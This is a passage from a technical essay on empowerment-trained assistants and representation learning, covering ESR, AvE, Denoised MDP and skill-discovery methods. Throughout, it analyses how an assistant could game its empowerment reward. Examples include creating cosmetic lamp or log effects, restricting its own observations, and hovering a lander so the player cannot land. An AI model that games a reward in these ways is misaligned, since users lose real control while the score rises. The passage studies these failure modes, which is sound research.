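These results are therefore weak evidence about whether the problem would arise in practice. The experiments mostly measured task success, reward or total empowerment, so a small cosmetic contribution to the score could also have gone unnoticed. A more direct test would add a switch board or a log to one of the grids, train an assistant in the usual way, and compare the user's score with how often she reaches her goals. The test could give the assistant enough time to provide both kinds of control in some trials but not in others, to show whether it neglects the useful kind only when it has to choose.

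## From hand-chosen coordinates to learned encoders

Whether a log or a lamp can raise an assistant's score in practice depends on how the assistant's outcome variable was defined. Du and colleagues hand-picked the coordinates for the Lunar Lander copilot they tested on real players. Later assistants used encoders that learned what to measure while the assistant learned to act.

### Scoring the spread of outcomes

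In their grid test, Du and colleagues could count outcomes directly. Their method, AvE (short for "assistance via empowerment"), simulated 1,000 random sequences of moves and took the logarithm of the number of different final arrangements of the person and the blocks. Counting doesn't work in Lunar Lander, where almost every simulated flight ends somewhere slightly different. Du and colleagues therefore replaced the count with a measure of spread:

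1. From the current state, simulate ten flights with random controls.
2. Record where the craft ends up each time.
3. Put all the recorded numbers in one list and calculate their variance.

The copilot's bonus was this variance multiplied by a weight. The game also tracks the craft's velocity, tilt, rotation and contact with the ground, but the bonus depended only on its position. If the controls had also changed the colour of a light on the craft, the bonus would have been the same.

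Variance is much quicker to calculate than channel capacity, so the copilot could keep learning while people played. It also gave broadly sensible results where Du and colleagues could compare it with true empowerment. Both measures were highest when a simulated pendulum stood upright. In the grid with the person trapped in the middle, an assistant using variance still succeeded every time, although the person needed 6.71 steps on average instead of 4.8. With the person trapped in a corner, it succeeded in 99% of trials but occasionally pushed a block onto the goal.

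Unlike capacity, variance depends on units. Suppose the bonus had included tilt as well as position, and the simulated flights from two places had these standard deviations:

| | Position | Tilt | Total variance with tilt in degrees | Total variance with tilt in radians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First place | 2 metres | 5 degrees | 29 | 4.01 |
| Second place | 1 metre | 10 degrees | 101 | 1.03 |

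A copilot would steer towards the second place if it measured tilt in degrees, and towards the first if it measured tilt in radians.

Putting all the numbers in one list also makes the variance depend on height. If every flight ends 0 metres to the side and 10 metres up, the list is 0, 10, 0, 10 and so on, and its variance is 25 even though all the flights end at the same point. At a height of 20 metres, the variance would be 100. If the software followed the published procedure literally, height alone could have raised the bonus.

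Variance has one advantage over capacity, because it depends on how far apart outcomes are. A pointer that moves by a millimetre adds almost nothing next to a boat that moves by a metre, provided both use the same units. But variance is a poor guide to the number of options. A person who can reach only the two ends of a two-metre track has a variance of 1 and an empowerment of 1 bit, while someone who can stop at any of eleven evenly spaced points along it has a variance of 0.4 and an empowerment of 3.46 bits.

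Variance also includes changes that nobody controls. A reviewer of the paper by Du and colleagues gave the example of a wheelchair that tries to empower its user. Using a pedestrian crossing almost always gets the user across the street, whereas jaywalking can end in many ways, so the wheelchair might prefer to jaywalk. Mutual information would subtract the part of this variety due to chance. Du and colleagues acknowledged that their measure assumes the amount of noise is the same everywhere and small compared with the effects of the actions.

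### The lander that could not land

The same reviewer asked whether the bonus would reward the copilot for preventing landings. Near the landing site, more of the simulated flights end there, so the variance falls just as the player is about to succeed. This fits the hovering that Du and colleagues saw when the bonus had too much weight. They tried weights from 0.00001 to 10 with simulated players and used 0.001 in the study with people.

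The simulated flights used random controls for a craft that the player and the copilot steered together. The bonus therefore measured how widely the craft could move, but not how much of that movement the player decided. The players' answers were consistent with this. On a seven-point scale, they agreed more strongly that the copilot trained with the bonus made parts of the task easier (6.4 against 5.55 without the bonus). They also reported more control over the craft (4.7 against 3.6), but that difference was not significant once Du and colleagues corrected for the number of questions. Players commented that the copilot made the craft more stable but left them less control over the sideways thrusters.

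### How ESR learns what to measure

Simulating random futures becomes impractical in large environments, and picking coordinates is difficult when the state is an image. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* avoids both with a method called Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR). It trains three encoders, each of which turns its input into a list of numbers, normally 100 of them:

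- φ(s, a_R, a_H) takes the current state s, the assistant's action a_R and the human's action a_H.
- φ′(s, a_R) takes the same input without the human's action.
- ψ(s⁺) takes a state from some random later time.

The encoders learn to match each moment with a state that followed it. The program draws N such pairs from past experience and adjusts the encoders so that each moment's list is more similar to the list for its own later state than to the lists for the other later states. It measures similarity with the dot product, multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results.

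If xᵢ is the list for moment i and yᵢ is the list for its later state, training maximizes

Σᵢ [ log ( exp(xᵢ·yᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xᵢ·yⱼ) ) + log ( exp(xᵢ·yᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ·yᵢ) ) ].

The first fraction is the probability the encoders assign to the correct later state given a moment, and the second is the probability they assign to the correct moment given a later state. Researchers call this a contrastive loss because it contrasts each true pair with false ones. ESR applies it twice, once to match φ with ψ and once to match φ′ with ψ.

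With enough data and flexible enough encoders, the dot products settle at

φ(s, a_R, a_H)·ψ(g) = log [ P(g | s, a_R, a_H) / P(g) ] − log C₁

φ′(s, a_R)·ψ(g) = log [ P(g | s, a_R) / P(g) ] − log C₂,

where g is a particular later state and C₁ and C₂ are constants. Subtracting the second line from the first removes P(g), the overall frequency of that state:

(φ − φ′)·ψ(g) = log [ P(g | s, a_R, a_H) / P(g | s, a_R) ] + log (C₂/C₁).

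Apart from the constant, this is how much more likely the later state became because of what the human did. In the example of the two buttons that turn a light red or green, one press in ten lights the wrong colour. When the colour is right, the ratio is 0.9/0.5, and its logarithm is 0.85 bits. When the colour is wrong, the ratio is 0.1/0.5, and its logarithm is −2.32 bits. The average is 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32 = 0.53 bits, which is the mutual information.

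ESR uses (φ − φ′)ᵀψ(g), the same dot product in matrix notation, as the assistant's reward. Training then repeats three steps:

1. The human and the assistant act together, and the program stores what happens.
2. The program trains the encoders on the stored experience.
3. The program trains the assistant by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to earn more of the reward that the encoders calculate.

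The paper points out that the constants do not affect which behaviour is best, which is true if every task lasts equally long. If the assistant can influence when a task ends, a positive constant at every step rewards it for delaying the end, and a negative one penalizes delay.

Real encoders only approximate the ratios, and learned estimates of empowerment can be poor. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* compared four existing estimators. One gave its maximum value almost everywhere, another gave virtually unbounded values, and a third failed. The fourth was reasonable but noisy, and captured only coarse trends.

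### Results with simulated people

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* first tested ESR on the block grid, extending the original two-block benchmark with harder versions that had five, seven and ten blocks. With two blocks, ESR eventually performed about as well as AvE but took longer to learn. With more blocks, ESR earned clearly higher rewards, while AvE did worse than an assistant that moved at random.

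In Overcooked, the human prepares dishes while the assistant moves ingredients and plates around the kitchen. The table gives the average reward in three kitchens. "Reward inference" is an assistant that tries to work out what the human wants.

| Kitchen | ESR | Reward inference | AvE | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
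| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

ESR performed best in all three kitchens, although it never received the cooking reward during training. But AvE and reward inference were weak baselines, since random actions beat AvE in every kitchen and reward inference in two. The most informative comparison is therefore probably with random actions, which ESR beat by 21% to 40%.

All the humans in these experiments were simulated. The Overcooked partner was a program trained by imitation, and the paper notes that real people may behave differently. The experiments show that maximizing a learned estimate of empowerment can help a partner with a fixed way of playing. They do not test how a person would respond to such an assistant, or what the assistant would learn from that response.

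### Where cosmetic effects can enter

The contrastive loss does not refer to meals, goals or anything else the human might care about. Any feature of the later state that helps with the matching improves the loss, and if it helps because it depends on the human's action, it also raises the reward.

Suppose a person presses one of two buttons. The choice of button sets the position of a door, which goes the wrong way one time in ten, and the colour of a lamp, which always works. An encoder is given the two states that follow one press of each button, and has to match each state to its button. It is right 90% of the time if it uses only the door, guessing when the door is in the same position in both states, and always right if it uses only the lamp. An encoder with room for just one of the two features would therefore do better to keep the lamp.

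Some useless features cancel out. The layout of the kitchen helps the encoders match a moment with its later state, but it helps φ and φ′ equally, so subtracting one from the other removes it. Cosmetic effects remain because they depend on what the human did.

Training can make this problem worse because the assistant influences the experience that the encoders learn from. Suppose the assistant happens to switch on a lamp that shows which button the person pressed last. Moments with the lamp on are easier to match, so the encoders learn to use the lamp. Those moments then earn a higher reward, so the assistant switches the lamp on more often and the encoders see more examples of it. This could not have happened with AvE's lander copilot, because its bonus covered only position.

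The loop can't start until the lamp has appeared in the stored experience fairly often. Before then, nothing trains the encoders to represent it, and switching it on earns little reward. An assistant seems more likely to happen upon a lamp that takes one action to switch on than a log that takes twenty coordinated actions to set up. Longer training and more capable assistants would reduce this obstacle.

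The paper itself warns about a different way to raise the score, in which the assistant restricts its own observations. This problem arises because ESR assumes that the human and the assistant share the same state. The paper gives no example, but the ceiling on effective empowerment, H(A | s), suggests one. Suppose a person at a fork always follows a sign that points left or right with equal probability. If the assistant can see the sign, it can predict her turn, and the score is zero. If the assistant covers the part of its camera that shows the sign, it can no longer predict her turn, but her later position still reveals it, so the score rises to one bit even though nothing has changed for her. The score therefore depends on what the assistant observes before she acts as well as on the outcome variable.

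ESR also requires the assistant to observe the human's actions, which the paper calls one of its main limitations and leaves for future work. Inferring the actions from what follows would be a natural solution, but it could inflate the score. For example, if a program infers which button a person pressed from the state of a lamp, its guesses will match the lamp perfectly even if they are often wrong.

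The paper also discusses the risk that an assistant will steer people away from goals that reduce their options. This risk is separate from the problem of cosmetic effects. Parents have fewer holiday choices than couples without children, but an assistant should not discourage people from having a family. The hovering lander is a small example of the same conflict.

### What the reward theorem assumes

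The case for ESR rests partly on a theorem connecting empowerment to reward. For a long enough horizon,

√E ≤ (β/e) J,

where E is the human's effective empowerment, added up over time with less weight on later steps, and J is the average reward the human achieves, on a scale from 0 to 1. The number e is about 2.718, and β measures how reliably the human chooses better actions. If β is 10 and E is 1 nat (1.44 bits), the average reward must be at least 0.27.

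The proof has three steps. First, over a very long horizon, the direct effects of a single action fade. The action still carries information about later states because it shows what the human wants, which determines where she will spend her time. The information between action and outcome therefore cannot exceed that between action and reward. Second, the action can carry much information about her reward only if her choices differ clearly from random ones. Third, in the proof's model of people, her choices can differ clearly from random ones only if some actions lead to substantial reward.

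The first step means that, at the horizons the theorem covers, empowerment is limited by how much a person's actions reveal about her goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' interface with swapped results shows that goals can be easy to read from events without being achieved. The ESR theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the person knows how the assistant will respond and chooses accordingly. Someone who understood the swap would press the other button. This part of the theorem may not hold for a user who is still getting used to an assistant.

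The theorem also assumes that every state remains reachable. Read strictly, this excludes a log that cannot be erased, because the person could never return to a state with a shorter log. It allows lamps and logs that someone can clear.

The most questionable assumption for an assistant is that people's rewards are spread uniformly over all the states. The number of states depends on how finely the designer describes the world, and cosmetic variables can multiply it. Suppose a kitchen has ten situations that differ in ways people care about, such as whether the soup is ready. Now add a log with 1,000 possible contents, which makes 10,000 states. The assumption treats all of them alike, so the share of the variation in a person's reward that depends on the kitchen is, on average,

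(10 − 1) / (10,000 − 1) = 0.09%.

The other 99.91% of the variation depends on the log, whereas all of it would depend on the kitchen if the state didn't include the log. In the theorem, adding cosmetic variables to the state therefore produces a population of people who hardly care about soup. The theorem can still be true, but its guarantee then applies to rewards that no real person has.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* notes that the argument also works for some other reward distributions, but generally needs a correction favouring the states that people are more likely to want. To calculate it, a designer would have to judge what people want, which the method was meant to avoid.

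Ji and colleagues, who include three of the researchers behind ESR, have since examined potential empowerment in the same way. They ask how well an agent in a given state could adapt once it learned its reward. With a finite number of states and rewards that favour no direction over another, higher empowerment guarantees more adaptation. If rewards favour some directions, a state with high empowerment may allow no adaptation. With continuous states, empowerment can be unlimited while the benefit is arbitrarily small. This is a serious limitation for assistants, because people's wishes are far from evenly spread and most physical quantities are continuous.

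### Later assistants

Researchers still use effective empowerment but have not settled on one way to choose the outcome variable. The assistants in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* worked in small grids, while the four-legged robot that learned to go to the ball relied on a hand-picked coordinate. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner found that the effective empowerment of language-model agents correlated with task success, but they did not train the agents to increase their empowerment.

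Ellis and colleagues' coding assistant uses no learned encoder of outcomes. Its state is the text of the program so far. The assistant suggests a continuation, and the programmer accepts or rejects it and then types something herself. Her effective empowerment is the information that the next token she types (a word or part of a word) carries about the later text. Ellis and colleagues estimate an upper bound on this information rather than the information itself. The bound is the unpredictability of the token given the text so far, which they estimate from the probability that a language model assigns to that token.

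They then choose the assistant's training examples by starting at a random point in an existing program and extending the completion for as long as

−log₂ P(completion | text so far) < η.

A completion has to be at least 80% likely in the tests with a simulated programmer (η = 0.32), but only at least 6.25% likely in the study with people (η = 4).

In this setting the ceiling is close to the true value, because a program's text is a log of what the programmer typed. If she deletes nothing, the later text always shows which token she chose, and her empowerment equals the unpredictability of her typing. A surprising variable name then counts for more than an important decision between two obvious alternatives. With η = 4, a choice between two equally likely algorithms uses one bit, so a training completion can continue past it. A choice among twenty equally likely variable names uses 4.3 bits,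 so the completion must stop there and leave the name to the programmer.

The harm from this is limited. At worst, the programmer names a variable she doesn't care about, or rejects a suggestion that uses the wrong algorithm. The assistant also learned from a fixed set of programs that another language model wrote to solve 4,138 competition problems, so it could not create new cosmetic choices for her.

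On 554 programming problems, an assistant built on Llama 3.1, a small language model, more than doubled the simulated programmer's success rate compared with the strongest alternative. In the study with 18 people, programmers accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, against 6.2% for the baseline. They also deleted less of the text they had accepted, 9.6 characters per suggestion instead of 12.9. The baseline was an untrained version of the same model, with suggestions capped at 20 tokens.

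The trained assistant in that study made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person compared with 333, and they were about half as long. People may have liked it mainly because it interrupted them less and stopped when it was unsure. That is useful in a coding assistant, but the study did not test whether the decisions left to the programmers were the ones that mattered to them.

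## Which variables empowerment-trained encoders keep

ESR's encoders can learn to track a useless lamp, but they also ignore many things, such as the layout of a kitchen. An agent trained to maximize empowerment might therefore learn which variables to represent without a designer listing them. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* makes the best case for this idea. It proves that an agent loses no empowerment by ignoring what develops on its own, and under some assumptions this result extends to what the agent's encoders learn. The guarantee does not cover things the agent can affect but has no use for.

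### Forward and backward representations

The paper studies agents that learn skills. The agent picks a skill z and carries it out, and a second network, the discriminator, tries to recover z from the starting state s₀ and a later state s⁺. The more reliably it can do this, the more information the outcome carries about the skill. The discriminator has the form

q(z | φ(s₀), ψ(s⁺)),

where the encoder φ describes the start and the encoder ψ describes the outcome. The paper calls φ the forward representation, because it groups states that offer the same futures. It calls ψ the backward representation, because it groups states that the agent reaches in the same ways. The theory assumes that both are minimal, meaning that two states share a code whenever swapping one for the other never changes the discriminator's answer.

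In the example of the two buttons that turn a light red or green, the light's colour before the person presses anything doesn't affect what the buttons will do, so φ discards it. Afterwards, which button she pressed can be inferred from the colour, so ψ keeps it. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* tested what happens when both encoders must group states the same way, using a small example in which two outcomes had the same futures but different pasts. When the discriminator had to treat them as one outcome, empowerment fell from 0.69 nats (one bit) to zero.

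For an outcome variable, the relevant encoder is ψ. ESR similarly uses φ to encode the current state and ψ to encode the later one.

### What the encoders can ignore

The paper divides the state into three parts. In a sailing boat, y could be the boat's position, which the sailor controls. The wind is w, which she does not control but which affects where the boat goes. A train passing on the shore is e, which she does not control and which makes no difference to the boat. The probability of the next state then splits into three factors:

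p(s′ | s, a) = p(y′ | y, w, a) · p(w′ | w) · p(e′ | e).

The train's later position carries no information about the sailor's skill, since it depends only on where the train started. She could still react to the train, for example by steering north whenever it passes, but the proof shows that this does not increase her empowerment. For each place the train might end up, there is a channel from her skill to the boat's position. She can always use the best of these channels by acting as though the train were going to end up in the corresponding place.

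This shows that at least one optimal set of skills does not depend on the train, but other optimal sets may. To rule those out, the paper assumes that the agent prefers policies whose actions depend as little as possible on the state. It also assumes that e can get from any value to any other. Under these assumptions, neither φ nor ψ depends on e.

It is harder to guarantee that ψ keeps everything in y and w. The paper proves that it does if the agent acts for a fixed number of steps n, y and w change deterministically, and for any two combinations of y and w there is a starting point from which the agent can reach both in n steps. An optimal set of skills then covers every reachable outcome, and one can tell from each outcome which skills could have led to it. But these conditions effectively limit the guarantee to y. If w is a wind that changes deterministically, it has only one possible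 value n steps after a given start, so no start can lead to two outcomes with different winds.

The experiments added noise to three simulated environments:

| Environment | Original state | Added noise |
|---|---|---|
| Point maze | 2 numbers | 5 numbers |
| Ant, a walking robot | 29 numbers | 10 numbers |
| Kitchen | Colour image, 64 × 64 pixels | 10 × 10 pixels |

The noise drifted over time, and the agent could not influence it. After training the agents with METRA, an existing skill-learning method, the researchers changed one part of the state at a time and recorded how much the representation varied. It varied at least about 1,000 times more with the original state than with the noise. In all three environments, a new agent also earned more reward when it learned from the frozen representation instead of the raw, noisy state. In the maze, a linear formula could recover the agent's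 position from the representation almost perfectly. Much larger networks also filtered out the noise, so limited network capacity probably does not explain the result.

This is good evidence that empowerment filters out things like leaves blowing outside a window. But all the distractors were uncontrollable, so the experiments do not show what happens to a distractor that the agent can control.

### A useless switch and a useful door

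The paper does not discuss that case, but its definitions imply that a switch with no effect except on its own position still belongs to y, because it depends on the agent's actions. Under the conditions of the guarantee, ψ must give the switch's two positions different codes, so a board of seven such switches would need 128 codes.

The paper does have an example of the opposite problem. An agent walks up to a door, which is locked or open at random. Any course of action that leads to the locked door is just as likely to lead to the open one. Observing which one occurred therefore gives no information about what the agent did, so ψ merges the two outcomes. The difference is still very important to a person who wants to get through.

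The forward representation still distinguishes the two doors, because an open door lets the person reach more futures. The person's empowerment is therefore higher at the open door, and an assistant that maximized empowerment would still have a reason to unlock a locked one. But it would be a mistake to use ψ as a general description of what matters to the person, because an assistant that saw the world only through ψ could not tell whether the door was locked.

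Using both representations does not always solve this. In the paper's counterexample, two states each offer one action that always leads to J and another that always leads to L. A third action leads to J 20% of the time from one state and 50% from the other, and otherwise to L. An agent that maximizes empowerment never uses the third action, because it only mixes the outcomes of the other two. As a result, neither φ nor ψ distinguishes the states, although someone who had to rely on the third action would notice the difference.

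### Encoding the start

In *Representation Learning and Skill Discovery with Empowerment*, Levy, Allievi and Konidaris (2025) also prove that empowerment favours good representations, but for a different encoder. Their encoder compresses what the agent observes before acting, and the agent chooses its actions from the compressed version. The outcomes remain raw observations.

The theorem compares any such encoder with one that outputs a sufficient statistic, here a description that keeps everything in the current observation that helps predict the next one. On average, no encoder gives the agent more empowerment than the sufficient statistic.

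Merging starting points can lower the empowerment score. Suppose a person stands at position 1 or position 3 on a line, with equal probability, and can step one place to the left or right. If the encoder distinguishes the two positions, her final position always shows which way she stepped, so the score is one bit. If it merges them, a step to the left ends at 0 or 2 and a step to the right ends at 2 or 4. Half the time she ends at 2, which reveals nothing about her step, so the score falls to half a bit.

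Merging has a second drawback, because the agent has to use the same skills from every start that shares a code. Levy and colleagues give the example of a square room. An agent in the top left corner has most of its options below and to the right, while an agent in the bottom right corner has them above and to the left. If both corners have the same code, many of the skills will send the agent into a wall.

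Levy and colleagues tested this in six simple environments by comparing a trained encoder with a fixed random one. When the agent saw a room as a grey image, its skills carried 8.2 bits of information with the trained encoder and 3.5 bits with the random one. The agent could also learn to reach goals using the trained representation, but it failed every goal-reaching task with the random one.

These results support using empowerment to decide what an agent should notice before it acts, but they do not help a designer choose an outcome variable, because the outcomes are raw observations throughout.

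### Why merging outcomes never pays

An encoder cannot add information about the person's actions, by the data-processing inequality, so merging outcomes cannot raise the score. The chain rule also gives the exact cost. If an encoder f merges two outcomes, y₁ and y₂, and leaves the others alone, then

I(A; Y) − I(A; f(Y)) = P(y₁ or y₂) · I(A; Y | y₁ or y₂).

The last factor is the information that the difference between y₁ and y₂ carries about the action, given that one of them occurred.

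In the room with four buttons that control a door and an indicator light, suppose the encoder merges "door open, light red" with "door open, light green". The door opens half the time, and the colour then shows which of two buttons the person pressed, so the merge loses ½ × 1 = 0.5 bits. Merging the two outcomes with the door closed loses the other half of the colour's one bit.

Merging two outcomes leaves empowerment unchanged only when both give the same evidence about which action the person took. The locked and open doors meet this condition, but the red and green lights do not. If a designer trains an outcome encoder to maximize empowerment, the training therefore does not reward merging outcomes that the person's actions can separate, however trivial the difference.

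A designer could force the encoder to merge some outcomes by limiting its size or penalizing long descriptions. But the encoder would score best by merging the outcomes where doing so loses the least information, so it might discard the state of an unreliable door before that of a reliable lamp.

### Controllable and relevant

The underlying problem is that a variable can be controllable without being relevant. Wang, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Denoised MDPs*, illustrate the four possible combinations with someone who opens a curtain to let in sunlight:

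- The curtain is controllable and relevant.
- A bird outside, which flies away when the curtain moves, is controllable but irrelevant.
- The weather is relevant but uncontrollable.
- A plane in the distance is neither.

For them, "relevant" means affecting the reward for a particular task. For an assistant, it would mean affecting anything the person could want, which would put cosmetic effects in the same category as the bird.

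An encoder trained to maximize empowerment would keep information about the bird, both because the bird responds to the curtain and because its absence records what the person did earlier. If she opens the curtain and closes it again, the curtain looks the same as before, but the missing bird still shows that she opened it.

Wang and colleagues designed Denoised MDP to keep only information that the agent can control and that affects its reward. The model learns to predict both images and rewards, and separates different kinds of information into different parts. They tested it on a simulated robot that had to press a button to turn a television picture green. The part of the model meant for useful information encoded the robot's arm, the button, a lamp on the desk and the greenness of the screen. The other part encoded the content of the video, the shaking of the camera and the flickering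 of the room's lights.

However, the main experiments used a simpler version of the method that removes only uncontrollable information. The full version, which would also remove the bird, took longer to train and sometimes performed worse. It was apparently difficult to separate the controllable things that matter from those that do not, even with a reward to learn from.

*Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (2024) criticizes Denoised MDP for overlooking uncontrollable factors that affect the reward. Wang and colleagues left these factors out of Denoised MDP deliberately. They reason that if the weather only adds to or subtracts from the amount of sunlight, opening the curtain is best whatever the weather. This reasoning would not apply to a traffic light, which a driver cannot control but has to obey.

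*CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) adds the same four categories to a large model that predicts video. Only the two controllable categories receive the agent's action, and a separate network has to predict the reward from the two relevant ones. On a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and the best expert demonstration scores 1, the change raised the average score from 0.175 to 0.199 on ten familiar tasks and from 0.246 to 0.307 on six altered versions of familiar tasks. In four new environments, neither model did meaningfully better than random behaviour.

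*CF-JEPA* (2026) uses no rewards. It divides the state into a controllable and an uncontrollable part and uses only the controllable part to choose actions. This works well when the background is distracting, but the paper acknowledges that it would fail if something uncontrollable interfered with the task, for example by blocking the view. The curtain and the bird would both end up in the controllable part, because the method has no reward with which to distinguish them.

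### Encoders that predict actions

Researchers had already trained encoders to find controllable variables without using empowerment. An inverse-dynamics encoder learns by looking at two moments and working out what the agent did in between. *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics* (2021) showed that this can filter out noise that develops independently of the agent. *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (2022) developed the idea into a method called AC-State, which minimizes the average of

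−log f( aₜ | φ(xₜ), φ(xₜ₊ₖ), k ).

Here f is the probability that the model assigns to the first action aₜ, given the encoded observations at the start and k steps later. Among encoders that allow aₜ to be predicted equally well, AC-State selects the one with the fewest distinct outputs.

Better predictions of the action mean that the encoded observations carry more information about it. Inverse-dynamics encoders therefore share empowerment's main strength and weakness. They can drop the plane, but their training does not encourage them to drop the bird.

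Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026), in *Sensorimotor World Models*, demonstrate this with a drawing of a triangle. The triangle always moved and turned, but in some versions the agent could not control the turning. They trained an encoder to support predictions of both the agent's actions and the next encoded state, then tried to redraw the triangle from the encoder's output. The redrawn triangle was sharp when the agent controlled the turning but blurred when it did not, because the encoder had dropped the triangle's orientation. The encoder kept or dropped the orientation regardless of whether it was useful to the agent.

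Inverse-dynamics encoders can also lose controllable variables by accident. Levine, Stone and Zhang (2024) found in *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* that AC-State may not look far enough ahead. Their proof uses small networks of states, similar to this walk. Each time a walker reaches a junction, she chooses between two paths that lead back to it. One passes a bench and then a pond, and the other passes only a mill. Moving from one place to the next takes one step.

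| Steps after leaving the junction | If she first took the pond path | If she first took the mill path |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bench | Mill |
| 2 | Pond | Junction |
| 3 | Junction | Bench or mill |
| 4 | Bench or mill | Pond or junction |

Up to the third step, working out her first choice doesn't require telling the pond from the mill, so the encoder can give them the same code. At the fourth step, the difference matters. In this walk, she can get from any place to any other within three steps, and AC-State was supposed to need to look only that far ahead. Levine and colleagues prove that if getting from any place to any other takes at most D steps, looking 2D² + D steps ahead is enough, except where the agent can return to a place only at regular intervals. They cover that case by adding a model that predicts the next encoded state.

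The training data also affect which variables the encoder keeps. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* trained AC-State in a maze with one added noise variable. When the agent that collected the data barely reacted to the noise, the encoder mostly discarded it. As the agent reacted more strongly, the encoder kept more of the noise, because it now helped predict the agent's actions. An agent that maximizes empowerment collects its own data, and in theory it has no reason to react to the noise.

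### Encoders that use rewards

Bisimulation does provide a reason to drop the bird. It merges two states if every action earns the same reward in both and leads to the same groups of merged states with the same probabilities. If the only reward is for sunlight, states that differ only in the bird can share a code.

The table compares the methods in the curtain example. The entries for empowerment and inverse dynamics follow from the theory and assume suitable data. "Reconstruction" refers to models that learn to reproduce the whole observation.

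| Method | Curtain (controllable, relevant) | Bird (controllable, irrelevant) | Weather (uncontrollable, relevant) | Plane (uncontrollable, irrelevant) | Uses rewards to choose what to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | No |
| Empowerment, outcome encoder | Keeps | Keeps | Drops | Drops | No |
| Inverse dynamics | Keeps | Keeps | Drops | Drops | No |
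| Denoised MDP, simpler version | Keeps | Keeps | Drops | Drops | Yes |
| Denoised MDP, full version | Keeps | Drops | Drops | Drops | Yes |
| Bisimulation | Keeps | Drops | Keeps | Drops | Yes |

Wang and colleagues point out that practical versions of bisimulation are usually based only on the agent's current behaviour, which loses the guarantee. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* tested one such version in a maze and found that the encoder largely ignored noise that changed independently at every step. The encoder kept much more of the noise when it drifted gradually, probably because the method includes a model that predicts the future, and gradual noise is predictable.

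The same experiments show a drawback of relying on a reward. When the reward depended only on the agent's horizontal position, the encoder became much less sensitive to the agent's vertical position, which the agent would need for almost any other task in the maze. Similarly, an assistant trained with a reward for sunlight would learn to ignore the bird, even if the person it later helped was a birdwatcher.

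## Measuring how far outcomes differ

A designer can also discount trivial differences without a reward, by measuring how far apart two outcomes are as well as whether an observer can tell them apart. Researchers have tested this mainly in skill discovery, where a robot with no task learns behaviours it may need later. They began measuring distance because robots that maximized information often learned behaviours that differed only trivially.

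### Skills that differ by a few degrees

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, introduced a method called DIAYN, which later researchers have used as a standard point of comparison. For each attempt, the program picks a skill code z at random, and a discriminator guesses it from each state the robot visits. The robot's reward is

log q(z | s) − log p(z),

where q(z | s) is the probability the discriminator gives to the correct code and p(z) is the probability of picking that code in the first place. The average reward is a lower bound on the mutual information between states and codes. DIAYN also encourages the robot to act as randomly as it can within each skill, so the full objective is

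I(S; Z) + H(A | S, Z).

With sixteen equally likely codes, a robot whose discriminator always identifies the code correctly earns log₂ 16 = 4 bits at every step. It could do this by walking in a different direction for each code, or by standing still and holding one knee at sixteen angles a degree apart, as long as the discriminator can read the angle. The second solution is much easier to learn, and once the robot has learned it, walking would add nothing to the reward.

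Eysenbach and colleagues anticipated this problem, warning that "a slight difference in states" is enough to make skills distinguishable. They expected randomness in the robot's actions to help, because a robot that moves erratically has to keep its skills well apart for the discriminator to recognize them. The randomness acts like sensor noise, so the discriminator can't reliably distinguish knee angles one degree apart if the knee wobbles by five. But the robot can also wobble less, which reduces its reward by an amount that depends on how much weight the designer gives to randomness.

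In 2018, a simulated two-legged runner called HalfCheetah learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds and to do flips. A four-legged robot called Ant learned to jump and to walk in curves, although none of its skills took it in a straight line.

Four years later, *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Park, Choi et al., 2022) reported much less variety when DIAYN used continuous codes. The Ant robot only took up different postures in place, even when the code was lengthened from two numbers to five. The discriminator could meet its objective by matching joint angles to codes. Earlier researchers had avoided this by giving the discriminator only the robot's position on the floor. The robot then learns to walk, but someone has to choose the variables, and the training rewards only moving around.

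### Straight-line distance

Park and colleagues wanted the robot to travel further without anyone choosing variables for it. They began with the score that a continuous discriminator gives to a skill. If φ encodes the state, s₀ is the starting state and s_T the final one, the score is, apart from a constant,

−½ ‖z − (φ(s_T) − φ(s₀))‖² = (φ(s_T) − φ(s₀))·z − ½ ‖φ(s_T) − φ(s₀)‖² − ½ ‖z‖².

The left-hand side is highest when the change in the encoded state equals the code exactly, so any further change lowers the score. On the right, the first term rewards change in the direction of the code, and the second penalizes large changes. Their method, LSD (Lipschitz-constrained Skill Discovery), keeps only the first term. Since an encoder could inflate that term by multiplying its output by a huge number, LSD also imposes a limit:

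‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖ for all states x and y.

The encoded change can therefore never exceed the change in the state itself, and moving a knee by one degree earns very little.

Park and colleagues compared LSD with six other methods on Ant and Humanoid, a two-legged robot. They divided the floor into squares and counted how many the robot visited in 200 sampled trajectories, averaging over eight training runs. LSD covered the most squares, even compared with methods that used hand-picked variables. With sixteen discrete codes, Ant learned five ways of moving around, six rotations, three poses and two flips.

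Straight-line distance depends on units, as variance does. Park and colleagues rescaled the variables in their walking experiments so that differences in scale would matter less. But dividing each variable by its usual spread could make a pointer that moves a millimetre count as much as a boat that moves a metre.

Trivial variables can also add up. Flipping a hundred switches, each recorded as 0 or 1, changes the state by √100 = 10 units, as much as walking ten metres if the state records position in metres. If the state is a camera image, turning on a lamp could change nearly every pixel, while unlocking a door might change none.

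### Rare changes

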